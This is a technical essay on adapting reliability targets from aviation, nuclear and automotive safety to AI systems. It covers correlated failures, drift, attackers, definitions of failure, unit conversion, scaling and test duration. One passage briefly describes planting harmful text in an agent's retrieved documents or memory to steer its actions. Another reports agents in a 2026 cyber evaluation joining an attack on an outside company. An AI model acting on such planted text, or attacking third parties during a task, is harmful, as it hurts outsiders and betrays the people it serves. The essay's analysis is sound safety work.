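Relays of the same type wear out at different times, but copies of a trained model all have the same faults from the first day, so one triggering condition can stop them all.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 delivery robots, each of which stops for an hour once in 10,000 hours. If the robots stop independently, one stops about every ten hours and the hospital hardly notices. If a shared fault stops them together, the hospital loses all 1,000 at once about every 14 months, even though the failure rate per robot is the same. A failure-rate limit taken from machines that fail one at a time would therefore allow simultaneous breakdowns, which those machines never had.

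Backups also don't protect against faults they share. Suppose three hardware channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the system follows the majority. If the channels fail independently, two or more fail on the same use about three times in a million. Three copies of one deterministic model with the same failure rate all give the same answer to the same input, so the majority is wrong once in 1,000 uses, as often as a single copy.

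This difference from older systems is easy to exaggerate. Airliners of one type also run identical software, and copies fail together only if they meet the triggering condition at the same moment, which two self-driving cars on different streets seldom do. The danger is greatest when something reaches every copy at once, such as a snowstorm, a new kind of road sign or a software update. A developer can limit the risk from an update by releasing it to a few copies first, but can't control how many copies a snowstorm reaches.

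The evidence for AI agents is recent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities gave the wrong reliability for the group. In July 2026, many of the OpenAI agents in one cyber evaluation joined the same attack on an outside company. This suggests that copies of a model may not fail independently, although agents that exchange messages can also lead one another into the same failure.

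### Different models with the same mistakes

The natural fix is to use backups that differ from one another. In conventional software, this means having separate teams write programs to the same specification and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. The teams had read ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way and chosen similar designs.

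In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with language models as the programmers. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded the programs that failed basic tests and put the rest in voting groups of three or five. They counted a group as reliable on a problem if the majority passed every test.

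Voting raised average reliability only a little, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five programs from the same model got only 24% of the possible gain. Telling a model to be unconventional made almost no difference. The best pairing of two models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the stronger model reached on its own.

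Part of this overlap may arise because some tests are harder than others. The researchers separated ordinary tests from extreme cases, but their calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard. Two programs' failures could therefore look correlated because both programs failed a hard test for unrelated reasons. This matters little to someone relying on the vote, since the majority is wrong either way. A shared mistake can also be hard to detect because it makes programs fail in different ways. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, and the researchers traced most of them to the same error in reasoning.

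Language models also agree on wrong answers to exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and reports that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether better models will make better backups for one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models make more similar errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The difference may come from the tasks. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models can easily pick the same one, while a program can go wrong in many more ways.

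Two models giving the same wrong answer is a safety concern because there is no disagreement to alert a person to check, so the error passes unnoticed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a measure that counts only matching wrong answers and corrects for matches expected by chance.

Correlations between pairs of models are also a poor guide to how often a large group will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no scheme that picks one of their answers could have got more than 94.8% right. If each model had missed half of the problems independently, all 67 would have missed the same one about once in 150 billion billion problems. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations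 between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the true figure.

Chen's result rests on only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the 17, because a grader with a faulty key would mark every correct model wrong. Still, in all the studies, models fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and even a modest overlap makes a safety calculation that assumes independence far too optimistic. If two models each fail once in 1,000 uses and share a tenth of their failures, both fail about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as independent models would.

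A backup may be safest if it isn't a learned model. Valiaveedu proposes a parallel system that follows fixed rules and takes over when the risk rises, like a reactor's separate protection system. The speed-limit rule for the train advice in the previous section is a simple example. Such a backup is possible only where someone can write the rule, which is easy for "never exceed the speed limit" and very hard for "never give misleading legal advice".

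### Drift and updates

When a relay wears out, a technician can replace it with another of the same type and keep relying on that type's record. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that software's service hours count as evidence of reliability only while the program, its environment and its mix of inputs all stay the same.

AI systems can break these conditions without anyone changing the model. When someone edits a company procedure, a maintenance assistant that looks up those procedures changes too, and an agent with a memory changes as it works. Pan and colleagues also discuss systems that turn their own experience into lasting changes to the model, and recommend treating each such change as a repair, which engineers should record as a new version, test again and monitor.

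Engineers also update conventional software, but they don't discard all their earlier evidence each time. They work out which parts an update could have affected and retest those parts. This works when they know which code they changed and what depends on it. Retraining an AI model can alter millions of parameters at once, and nobody can easily show that the model's handling of, say, foreign addresses is unaffected. The update may well have improved the model, but developers can't determine that from its record before the update.

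Drift in the inputs is easier to manage. Pai suggests stating failure probabilities only for a period when the mix of inputs should stay stable. The parcel depot could set separate limits for ordinary months and for December.

### People who look for failures

An AI model, unlike a mechanical part, can fail more often after someone discovers a weakness and tells others about it. JAA's guidance covers outside events such as gusts, icing and lightning but explicitly excludes sabotage, so the resulting probabilities do not include failures that someone causes deliberately.

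Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million ordinary messages a month and gives a dangerous answer to one in ten million of them, or ten a month. Then someone finds a wording that always produces such an answer and posts it online, and 50,000 people each try it once that month. The chatbot now gives about 50,010 dangerous answers that month, or one for every 2,000 messages. In Pai's formula, the model and its list of mishandled inputs have stayed the same, but attackers have made one of those inputs common.

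Someone other than the user can attack an AI agent. Pan and colleagues describe attacks that plant harmful text in the documents an agent retrieves or in its memory, which can steer what the agent later does for someone else.

A developer could follow aviation and exclude attacks from the failure rate, covering them under separate security rules. That seems reasonable for a braking system on a guarded airfield. It is harder to defend for a public chatbot, because anyone can attack it from home at almost no cost, and attempts to misuse it are a normal part of its traffic. A developer who does exclude attacks should say so when publishing the rate. Limiting what a successful attack can achieve also helps. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent few permissions and enforcing them with separate controls that the agent cannot waive.

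### Tasks with no agreed definition of failure

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to AI agents. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed mix of tasks to average over. The conditions also shift as the surrounding software changes. And people disagree about what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way.

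For example, an airline's agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check because the caller had the booking number. The caller got the right result and nobody was harmed, but a thief who guessed the number could have changed the booking too.

Suppose such an agent handles 1,000 bookings. It completes 950 correctly, but skips the identity check in 60 of those. It gets 30 wrong and passes the other 20 to a human because it is unsure. Counting every booking that the agent did not complete correctly gives a failure rate of 5%. Pan and colleagues would count the skipped checks as failures and the handovers as successes, which gives 9%. Counting only wrong bookings gives 3%. If an airline borrowed a 4% limit from another engineered system, the same agent could pass or fail depending on what the airline counted as a failure.

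Even researchers who write tests for AI agents make mistakes in them. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

A developer can fix much of this by writing down what counts as a failure before collecting data. This is practical for an agent that changes bookings, but nobody can list the failures in advance for an assistant that attempts whatever its users ask.

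### Measuring agents without a failure rate

Rabanser and colleagues measured several properties that safety engineers care about instead of a single failure rate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. A language model judged whether the agents had broken rules.

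Consistency is the property most directly related to failure rates. Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 60% of their attempts. Agent A always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, while agent B completes each task three times out of five. The researchers measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² across all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04.

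Agent A fails like conventional software, so Pai's formula fits it, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Agent B may succeed today and fail tomorrow on an identical request, so the formula would need a probability of failure for each input instead of a plain right or wrong. Repeating a task doesn't help agent A. If agent B's attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time, but this is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt.

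All 15 models had low consistency, even though the researchers removed the deliberate randomness from the models' answers wherever they could. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, and so vary more between attempts.

The agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. A failure rate that a developer measures with one set of wordings may therefore not hold for customers who word their instructions differently.

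The results on predictability were mixed. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. That match alone doesn't help users decide which results to check, since an agent could state 70% confidence on every task and succeed on 70% of them. Models' ability to tell their likely successes from their likely failures generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA.

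Newer models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. But 26 tasks are far too few to detect a violation that happens once in 10,000 tasks. The researchers also weight the worst violations only four times as heavily as the mildest, whereas the FAA's strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a million. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

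Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be always consistent, but note that today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their evidence comes from two tests with one agent setup for each, and other setups could give different results. It still counts against assuming that a more capable model has a proportionately lower failure rate.

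### Harm when every part works

Nancy Leveson, who ran the programming experiment with Knight, has a more basic objection to measuring safety by failure rates. She argues that accidents can come from the way parts interact, even when each part does what its designers intended, so a system can be both reliable and unsafe.

Pan and colleagues give the example of an AI maintenance assistant that retrieves a procedure the company has since replaced. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it and makes a wrong repair. The search tool found a relevant document, the model summarised it accurately, and the technician followed instructions. An engineer who combined the failure rates of the search tool, the model and the technician would miss this accident, because none of the three appears to have failed.

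The search tool failed if its specification required it to check whether the procedure was current. Otherwise, the mistake was in the specification, which is one of the causes Ricque listed. In that case, a record of component failures will not include the accident unless someone notices the missing requirement.

Older industries know about this problem. JAA asks designers to consider the hazards of a system's normal response to unusual conditions as well as those of its failures. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers caused by the limits of sensors and software that are working as designed. But the best-known numerical limits, such as those in ISO 26262, cover failures. An AI developer can avoid this problem by counting harm from the whole service. For example, a company could count wrong repairs per 1,000 jobs before and after it introduces the assistant, which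 would include accidents in which nothing failed.

### Effects on a borrowed rate

A failure rate borrowed from an older system is too lenient if an AI system could meet it and still do more harm than the older system did. The rate is meaningless if nobody can tell whether the AI system meets it, or if the evidence measures something other than that rate.

| Difference | Effect on the borrowed rate | Possible repair |
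|---|---|---|
| Regulators calculate rates for hardware and leave out software errors | Meaningless for the model, because the figure covers other causes | Count wrong outputs as failures, and require rigorous development as well |
| The failure rate depends on the mix of inputs | Meaningless unless the developer states the mix | Measure each kind of input separately and recombine the rates when the mix changes |
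| Identical copies share every fault | Too lenient, because the average hides simultaneous failures | Limit simultaneous failures separately, and release updates to a few copies first |
| Different models make some of the same mistakes | Too lenient wherever the calculation assumes independent backups | Measure joint failures directly, or use a backup with fixed rules |
| Updates and drift change the system or its inputs | Meaningless where the evidence comes from an earlier version or a different mix | Test again after each change, and limit the period that a rate covers |
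| Attackers seek out rare failures | Too lenient, because the old figure assumes that nobody is trying | Report attacks separately, and restrict what the system is able to do |
| People disagree about what counts as a failure | Meaningless | Define failure in writing first, including skipped checks and handovers; no full repair for open-ended assistants |
| Harm occurs although no part fails | Too lenient, because the count leaves out some accidents | Count harm from the whole service and compare it with the service before AI |

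## Converting the rate and assigning it to the AI component

After finding a suitable class of older systems and defining failure in writing, a developer still has to adjust the borrowed failure rate before the team training the model can use it. The rate is probably in the wrong unit, doesn't account for how many people will use the system, and limits the failures of a whole machine in which the model is only one part. The adjustments require little more than multiplication, but each includes an assumption that can change the answer tenfold or more.

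### Choosing the unit

A single product can need failure rates in several units. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to watch patients' heart monitors. The system can raise a false alarm at any moment, so the hospital should count false alarms per hour. It can miss a cardiac arrest only when one happens, so the hospital should count misses per demand, meaning per occasion on which the system has to act. If the system also writes a summary of each patient's night, dangerous mistakes in the summaries need a rate per task. A patient who wants to know the total risk from these failures needs a risk per person, usually per year.

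To convert a failure rate from one unit to another, the hospital has to know how often the system could fail. Say the system misses one arrest in 200, and each bed has an arrest once in 20,000 hours. It then misses one about every 4 million bed-hours, or every 15 years on a ward with 30 beds. A patient who stays five days has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of an arrest that the system misses. These figures all describe the same device, but "one failure in 4 million hours" sounds much safer than "one in 200".

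On a cardiac ward where arrests are ten times as common, the same system would miss one every 18 months. Its failure rate per demand would still be one in 200, as long as the arrests were of similar kinds. Rates per demand therefore transfer better between places, while rates per hour are more useful for estimating the harm to expect in one place.

A rate per person per year suits rules that limit how much risk a person may bear, whatever the source. Several machines may have to share such a limit. If a warehouse worker may face at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by robots, and works among 20 of them, an equal share for each robot is a 1 in 2 million chance per year.

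Hours are a poor unit for AI systems that do separate tasks at different speeds. *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, a web page on estimating the risk of delegating work to AI, starts from a fatal accident rate for airlines of about one in 10 million flight hours. Assuming that an AI task takes 30 seconds, it concludes that matching aviation would require at most about one critical failure in a billion tasks. By the same method, a model that took three seconds would have to be ten times more reliable per task, although it did the same work and could do the same damage. If we instead counted the time a person would need for the task, say an hour, the limit would be one failure in 10 million tasks, more than a hundred times looser than one in a billion. Setting the limit directly per task avoids this problem, but the developer then has to define what counts as one task.

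### From steps to tasks

AI agents often work through a long series of steps, such as opening a file, running a search or filling in a form. If each step fails with probability p, and one failed step makes the whole task fail, an agent completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right completes a 1,000-step task with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it fails nearly two such tasks in three.

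| Failure rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When rates are small, multiplying the failure rate per step by the number of steps gives a good estimate of the failure rate per task. If a refund takes 20 steps, the refund firm with a target of one serious failure in 10,000 tasks could allow one in 200,000 steps. The estimate becomes inaccurate when the product gets near one. In the 1,000-step example, it would give a task failure rate of 100%.

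The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but agents' mistakes often come in clusters. An agent might misunderstand one task in 100 and get 100 of that task's 1,000 steps wrong, but make no mistakes in its other tasks. Its failure rate per step would still be one in 1,000, yet it would complete 99% of its tasks. The formula also leaves out recovery. If an agent notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, its effective failure rate is one in 10,000 per step, and it completes 90% of the 1,000-step tasks. Anyone who can count failed tasks directly should do so, and use the formula only for tasks longer than any the agent has attempted.

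### From one user to a billion

A limit that suits a few thousand machines may allow a great deal of harm when a billion people use the system. Aviation authorities set a limit of one in 10 million per hour for all the systems of an aircraft together. The table applies this limit to the 78.3 million hours that Boeing counted for commercial jets in 2025, and to a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users who each spend five minutes a week on it. The five minutes, the 130 people on each aircraft and the ten hours that one passenger flies in a year are assumptions.

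| | Airliners | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use per year | 78.3 million | 5.2 billion |
| Events per year at 1 in 10 million hours | 8 | 520 |
| People in each event | 130 | 1 |
| People affected per year | about 1,000 | 520 |
| Yearly risk to one user | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2.3 million |

The chatbot has 66 times as many events as the airliners but affects about half as many people. To have as few events as the airliners, it would need a rate of one event per 660 million hours. If its users spent 20 minutes a week on it instead of five, it would have about 2,080 events a year at the original rate.

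The last row gives individual risk, the chance that one particular person comes to harm in a year. Societal risk is the total harm to everyone, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. If every chatbot event killed the user, each user's risk would be slightly lower than the one in two million that the American nuclear regulator allows for prompt death near a reactor, but 520 people would die every year. If 2,000 people lived within a mile of a reactor that just met that limit, the reactor would kill about one of them every 1,000 years.

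Whether the chatbot should have a stricter limit than the reactor depends on whether individual or total risk matters more. A user deciding whether to open the chatbot has reason to care only about individual risk, while a health ministry that has to treat the injured will look at the total. The chatbot's benefits also grow with the number of users, so each user's balance of risk and benefit stays the same however many others use it. This is a good defense of the chatbot when the people at risk are the people who benefit. It fails for harm to outsiders, such as victims of fraud committed with the chatbot, because their number can grow while they gain nothing.

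Limits on total harm also have a practical weakness, because they depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a regulator allows each company 100 events a year, a chatbot company could split into ten and be allowed 1,000 in total, with the same users and model. A regulator can avoid this by setting the total for the whole activity and dividing it among companies by hours of use, but the limit then becomes a rate per hour again.

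### The same number of failures all at once

The chatbot's 520 events could come as about ten a week, scattered around the world, or as one flawed update a century that harms 52,000 users on the same day. Both patterns average 520 events a year, and each user's risk is the same.

Hospitals could probably treat ten extra patients a week without noticing, but they couldn't treat 52,000 in a day if many of them lived in the same few cities. When failures are scattered, the developer can also look for a cause after the first dozen and perhaps prevent most of the rest. The flawed update would come without warning, and a good record hardly helps to rule it out. If it has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year, a company still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without it.

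Safety engineers deal with this by plotting how often accidents harm at least a given number of people, and setting stricter frequency limits for larger accidents. Some regulators require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer. If 520 single deaths a year were tolerable, that rule would allow an event with 52,000 deaths about once in 5 million years, instead of the once a century that would give the same average number of deaths. There is still a reason to want separate limits if one believes, reasonably, that a death is no worse for happening on the same day as others, because overwhelmed hospitals and disrupted services cause further deaths that the simple average leaves out.

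Copies of a model share the same faults, so one fault can harm many users at once. An AI developer therefore needs to limit both the failure rate per hour or per task and how often more than a set number of users are harmed together.

### Whether growth has loosened the aviation limit

In the 2024 mailing-list exchange about the one-in-a-billion limit, Phil Koopman argued that growth in air traffic has made the limit too permissive. A 1988 FAA circular describes extremely improbable conditions as ones that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Popular types now have more aircraft and more equipment that can fail catastrophically, and the aircraft may fly more hours over more years. Koopman thought the limit might easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is still that no aircraft of a type should ever suffer such a failure.

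A rough calculation supports that range. If a popular type has 8,000 aircraft that each fly 3,500 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 700 million hours in total. A failure condition that just met the limit would happen 0.7 times on average over those hours, so there would be about an even chance of at least one catastrophe from that condition alone. The limit would have to be about seven times stricter to reduce that chance to one in ten, and about 70 times stricter to reduce it to one in 100.

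Others in the exchange scaled the limit to all airliners, and one calculated that a single failure condition at the limit would cause a catastrophe every six to ten years. Derek Jones replied that he did not consider this extremely improbable. His objection is weaker than Koopman's, because the FAA's description covers one type of aircraft and the calculation covered every type in service. With Boeing's flight hours, the interval would be about 13 years.

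None of this means that airliners have become more dangerous. The limit for all systems together would allow about eight catastrophes a year at current traffic, while IATA's figures imply about six fatal accidents a year from all causes, including pilot error and weather. The systems must therefore be doing considerably better than the limit requires. A passenger's risk on any one flight doesn't depend on the number of other flights, so the growth objection matters only to someone who cares about societal risk.

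Koopman mentioned another reason not to tighten the number. Once the calculated probability of failure is low enough, most of the remaining danger comes from failures that nobody anticipated in the design. A stricter limit on the anticipated failures would then cost money and prevent few accidents.

Cars are in use for far more hours than aircraft, but each accident harms fewer people. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, which is 110 billion hours at 30 miles an hour. If every car met Mobileye's limit of one fatal accident per billion hours, there would be about 110 fatal accidents a year. Jones thought numbers like this would make self-driving car incidents routine. But Koopman pointed out that a catastrophic car accident involves one or two people on average, compared with 100 to 200 for an airliner, so a year of those car accidents would kill about as many people as one airliner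 crash.

Koopman also noted that under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, whether an event counts as improbable depends on how likely it is for any single vehicle, not for the fleet. A steering fault that just meets the strictest hardware limit, one in 100 million hours, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a car that runs for 10,000 hours. In a fleet of 10 million such cars, it would occur about 1,000 times.

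Airlines took decades to outgrow their limit, whereas an AI product's user base can grow tenfold in a year or two. A developer can prepare by choosing the most events it would accept in a year and calculating the rate from expected use. If the chatbot company accepts ten events a year, it needs a rate of one in 520 million hours now, and one in about 1 billion hours when use doubles. If the company can't improve the model as fast as it gains users, it will have to restrict the product's riskier features, slow its growth or admit that it has accepted a higher total.

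### Giving the model its share

Converting and scaling the rate gives the developer a target for the whole system. The developer must then divide this target among the parts, which engineers do with a fault tree. If any one of several parts can cause the accident alone, their failure probabilities add up, so their shares must total no more than the system's target. If the accident happens only when two independent parts both fail, their probabilities multiply, so each part can be much less reliable.

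The components' shares of the allowed failure rate don't have to be equal. Suppose a system may fail once in 1,000 uses, and has three conventional parts that each fail once in 100,000 uses and one learned component. The conventional parts use up 3% of the allowance, which leaves 97% for the learned component. Splitting the allowance equally among the four would make the learned component's target about four times stricter than the system requires.

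In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai works through a full example of a braking aid for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network detects "No Entry" signs, and the aid warns the pilots if they are approaching one. The aid can also brake, but Pai's analysis leaves that out. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour.

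An earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues allotted missed signs a failure rate of four in 10,000 per flight. The full limit would allow four in 1,000 on a four-hour flight, so missed signs received about a tenth of the total. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so the rate for each sign is two in 10,000, which Pai calls a rate per taxi operation. The units matter because if the four in 10,000 had been per flight hour, a four-hour flight with two signs would have given eight in 10,000 per sign, four times looser.

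The people training the network still can't tell from the target how good the network has to be, because the network processes single images and the aid's decision is based on 12. At 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The network has to recognise signs from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or roughly 1.2 seconds, for detection. The aid confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses a sign when the network fails to find it in at least 7.

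If the network misses each image independently with probability m, the probability of missing the sign is the binomial sum

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) mᵏ (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images the network misses. The sum equals two in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that rate the aid would miss about one sign in 20,000, four times better than the target. A network that fails to see the sign in a tenth of its images can therefore be good enough.

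The result is sensitive to the choice of formula. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counting rare events, and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 with 5 detections needed to confirm a sign. Under Pai's binomial formula, a network with a miss rate of 0.19 and the same confirmation rule would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the target.

Pai also calculates how many test images the developer needs. The measured miss rate will differ somewhat from the true one, and the developer can tolerate an error of at most 0.024, the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. He halves this to 0.012 for safety. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of images, about 26,400 independent images are enough to keep the chance of a larger error below one in 1,000. Halving the permitted error again would quadruple the number. Pai considers the formula pessimistic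 and expects that other methods could justify smaller samples.

### When the misses come together

The 12 images are only about a tenth of a second apart, so they are nearly identical. If glare hides the sign in one, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, and voting does not reduce the error rate. The aid then misses one sign in ten, just as the network misses one image in ten. This is 500 times the target, even though the network meets its requirement exactly.

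Much weaker correlation would also make the aid exceed the target rate. Suppose glare makes the network miss all 12 images on one approach in 1,000, and the network's other misses are independent. If the overall miss rate per image is still 0.1, the aid misses about one sign in 950, five times as many as the target allows. A test that measures only the miss rate per image could not distinguish this network from one whose misses are all independent.

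For an agent with 1,000 steps, clustered failures were better than scattered ones because a single failed step ruined a task, so clustering meant that fewer tasks failed. The braking aid fails only when many images fail together, so clustering makes it fail more often. A developer has to work out which case applies to know whether assuming independence overestimates or underestimates the system's failure rate.

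The formula makes stricter targets look too easy to meet for the same reason. If the aid had to meet the limit for hazardous failures, its target would be 10,000 times stricter. If the images were independent, the network could meet that target by lowering its miss rate from about 12% to 3%. A fourfold improvement in a camera system is very unlikely to make it 10,000 times safer. Nearly all of the apparent gain comes from assuming that 12 pictures of the same sign are 12 separate chances to see it.

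Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He defends assuming independence because he does so only to write the requirements, and developers must not rely on it when checking whether the network meets them. They have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. One requirement is the original target of at most two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, so a component that passes every test will meet the target however correlated the images are. He also argues that requirements derived from random misses are a tolerable minimum, because random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong.

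The first part of the defence works, but it means that safety has to be shown by testing whole approaches to a sign. A network can meet the requirement per image and still fail the requirement per sign by a factor of 500, so the figure of 0.1 is a useful training goal but provides no evidence of safety. The argument about best and worst cases is less convincing, because nearly every network falls somewhere between always right and always wrong, including ones that miss far too many signs.

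Test images can also be correlated. A camera taking ten images a second would collect 26,400 in 44 minutes, but they would show the same few signs repeatedly in the same weather. To get 26,400 independent images, the developer might need one from each of 26,400 approaches, in the mix of airports, seasons and lighting that the aircraft will encounter.

Pai leaves out false positives, such as warnings about signs that aren't there, and says this makes the current requirements too optimistic. Requiring 3 detections instead of 6 would make missed signs much rarer, but more shadows and advertisements would trigger warnings, and pilots who get many false warnings may start to ignore real ones.

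### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks developers for the kind of link that Pai is trying to build. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning says that when a learned component needs a quantitative safety assessment, the developer should use performance measurements to make a cautious estimate of how likely each kind of failure is. The risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system, so the existing limits for each failure condition still apply, with no special number for AI. The developer has to work out what those limits imply for the model. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from a European helicopter conference, offers another way to do this for models that choose between two answers.

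EASA admits that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. It warns that a model's measured error is an average. Suppose the braking aid's network misses 2% of images by day and 42% at night, and a fifth of taxiing happens at night. Its average miss rate is 10%. Even if the images are independent within each period, the aid misses about a fifth of the signs at night and almost none by day. Overall it misses about 4% of signs, nearly 200 times the target. In its example procedure, EASA therefore tells developers to look for conditions in which errors concentrate, and to restrict the system's use there or protect against them in the design. It also tells developers who duplicate a part for safety to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated.

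More importantly, EASA will for now accept only applications whose learned components need neither of the two highest development assurance levels, which are normally required for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The next level down covers major failure conditions, whose limit is one in 100,000 flight hours. Someone who cites one in a billion as aviation's standard for AI is therefore citing a limit for functions that regulators don't yet trust AI to perform. That limit is 10,000 times stricter than the one for the most serious functions they would normally consider for AI.

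The industry committees writing the first international standard for learned components have set the same boundary. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the standard to the third level and below, and to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The draft follows the traditional approach to failure rates, a question Pai had described in 2023 as controversial. It treats a finished model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and only the hardware as failing at random. But it also requires performance thresholds derived from the requirements for the whole system, and accepts that the model will make some errors.

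The two positions are similar in that both give the developer a maximum error rate for the model, derived from the safety assessment. They differ on whether that rate is a failure probability, which an engineer could enter in a fault tree, or a test that the model passes or fails. This would matter to someone designing backups, because a model that is simply "correct" has no failure probability to combine with the backup's.

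Neither document is final. The committees received about 1,800 comments on an early ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its concept paper that extends to systems operating without a person present and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and suggests asking applicants how their evidence connects to the safety assessment, but it gives no numerical target there either.

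### Common mistakes in published comparisons

The easiest mistake to make is comparing a target for one failure condition with an accident rate for the whole aircraft. *Cross-Domain Benchmarks* has a table that lists aviation's target as one in a billion per hour and its achieved rate as one in 10 million. The target covers one failure condition, while the achieved rate covers fatal accidents from every cause, so the table wrongly suggests that airlines miss their target by a factor of 100. A hundred conditions, each at the target rate, would together produce the achieved rate. The page then compares the accident rate with a guess for AI and concludes that AI is 1,000 times worse.

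That guess also has inconsistent units. The page gives the rate of critical AI failures as one in 10,000 tasks in one place and one in 10,000 hours in the table. Its tasks last 30 seconds, so one in 10,000 tasks is about one in 83 hours of work, or 120 times the rate in the table. The page therefore gives the gap between AI and aviation as a factor of 100,000 in one place and 1,000 in the other.

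A third mistake is to present a calculated rate as an achieved one. The same table lists one damaged core per 100,000 reactor-years as nuclear power's achieved rate. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of only about a fifth of that time, and at least five of their cores have been damaged. The figure could come from a safety analysis of a particular plant, but the industry has not achieved it in service. The table also compares it with a "critical system failure" in AI, with no explanation of what such a failure would damage.

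The current version of DO-178, the aviation software standard, sets rules for developing software and deliberately avoids failure probabilities, as Pai notes. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for certifying AI systems, nevertheless describes the standard as setting an acceptable failure probability, such as one in a billion per hour for flight control. *Cross-Domain Benchmarks* assigns the same rate to software at the standard's highest level. *Bounding the Black Box* also reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. If that is right, the credit belongs to the standard's development rules rather than to a numerical limit.

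## Showing that the target has been met

The most direct way for a developer to show that an AI component meets its target failure rate is to run it and count the failures. The shortest convincing test is one with no failures. If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence, T must be long enough that a system failing at exactly the target rate would pass only 5% of the time. This requires rT to be about 3, so the test must last about 3 divided by the target rate.

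| Target | Failure-free test needed | Time for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

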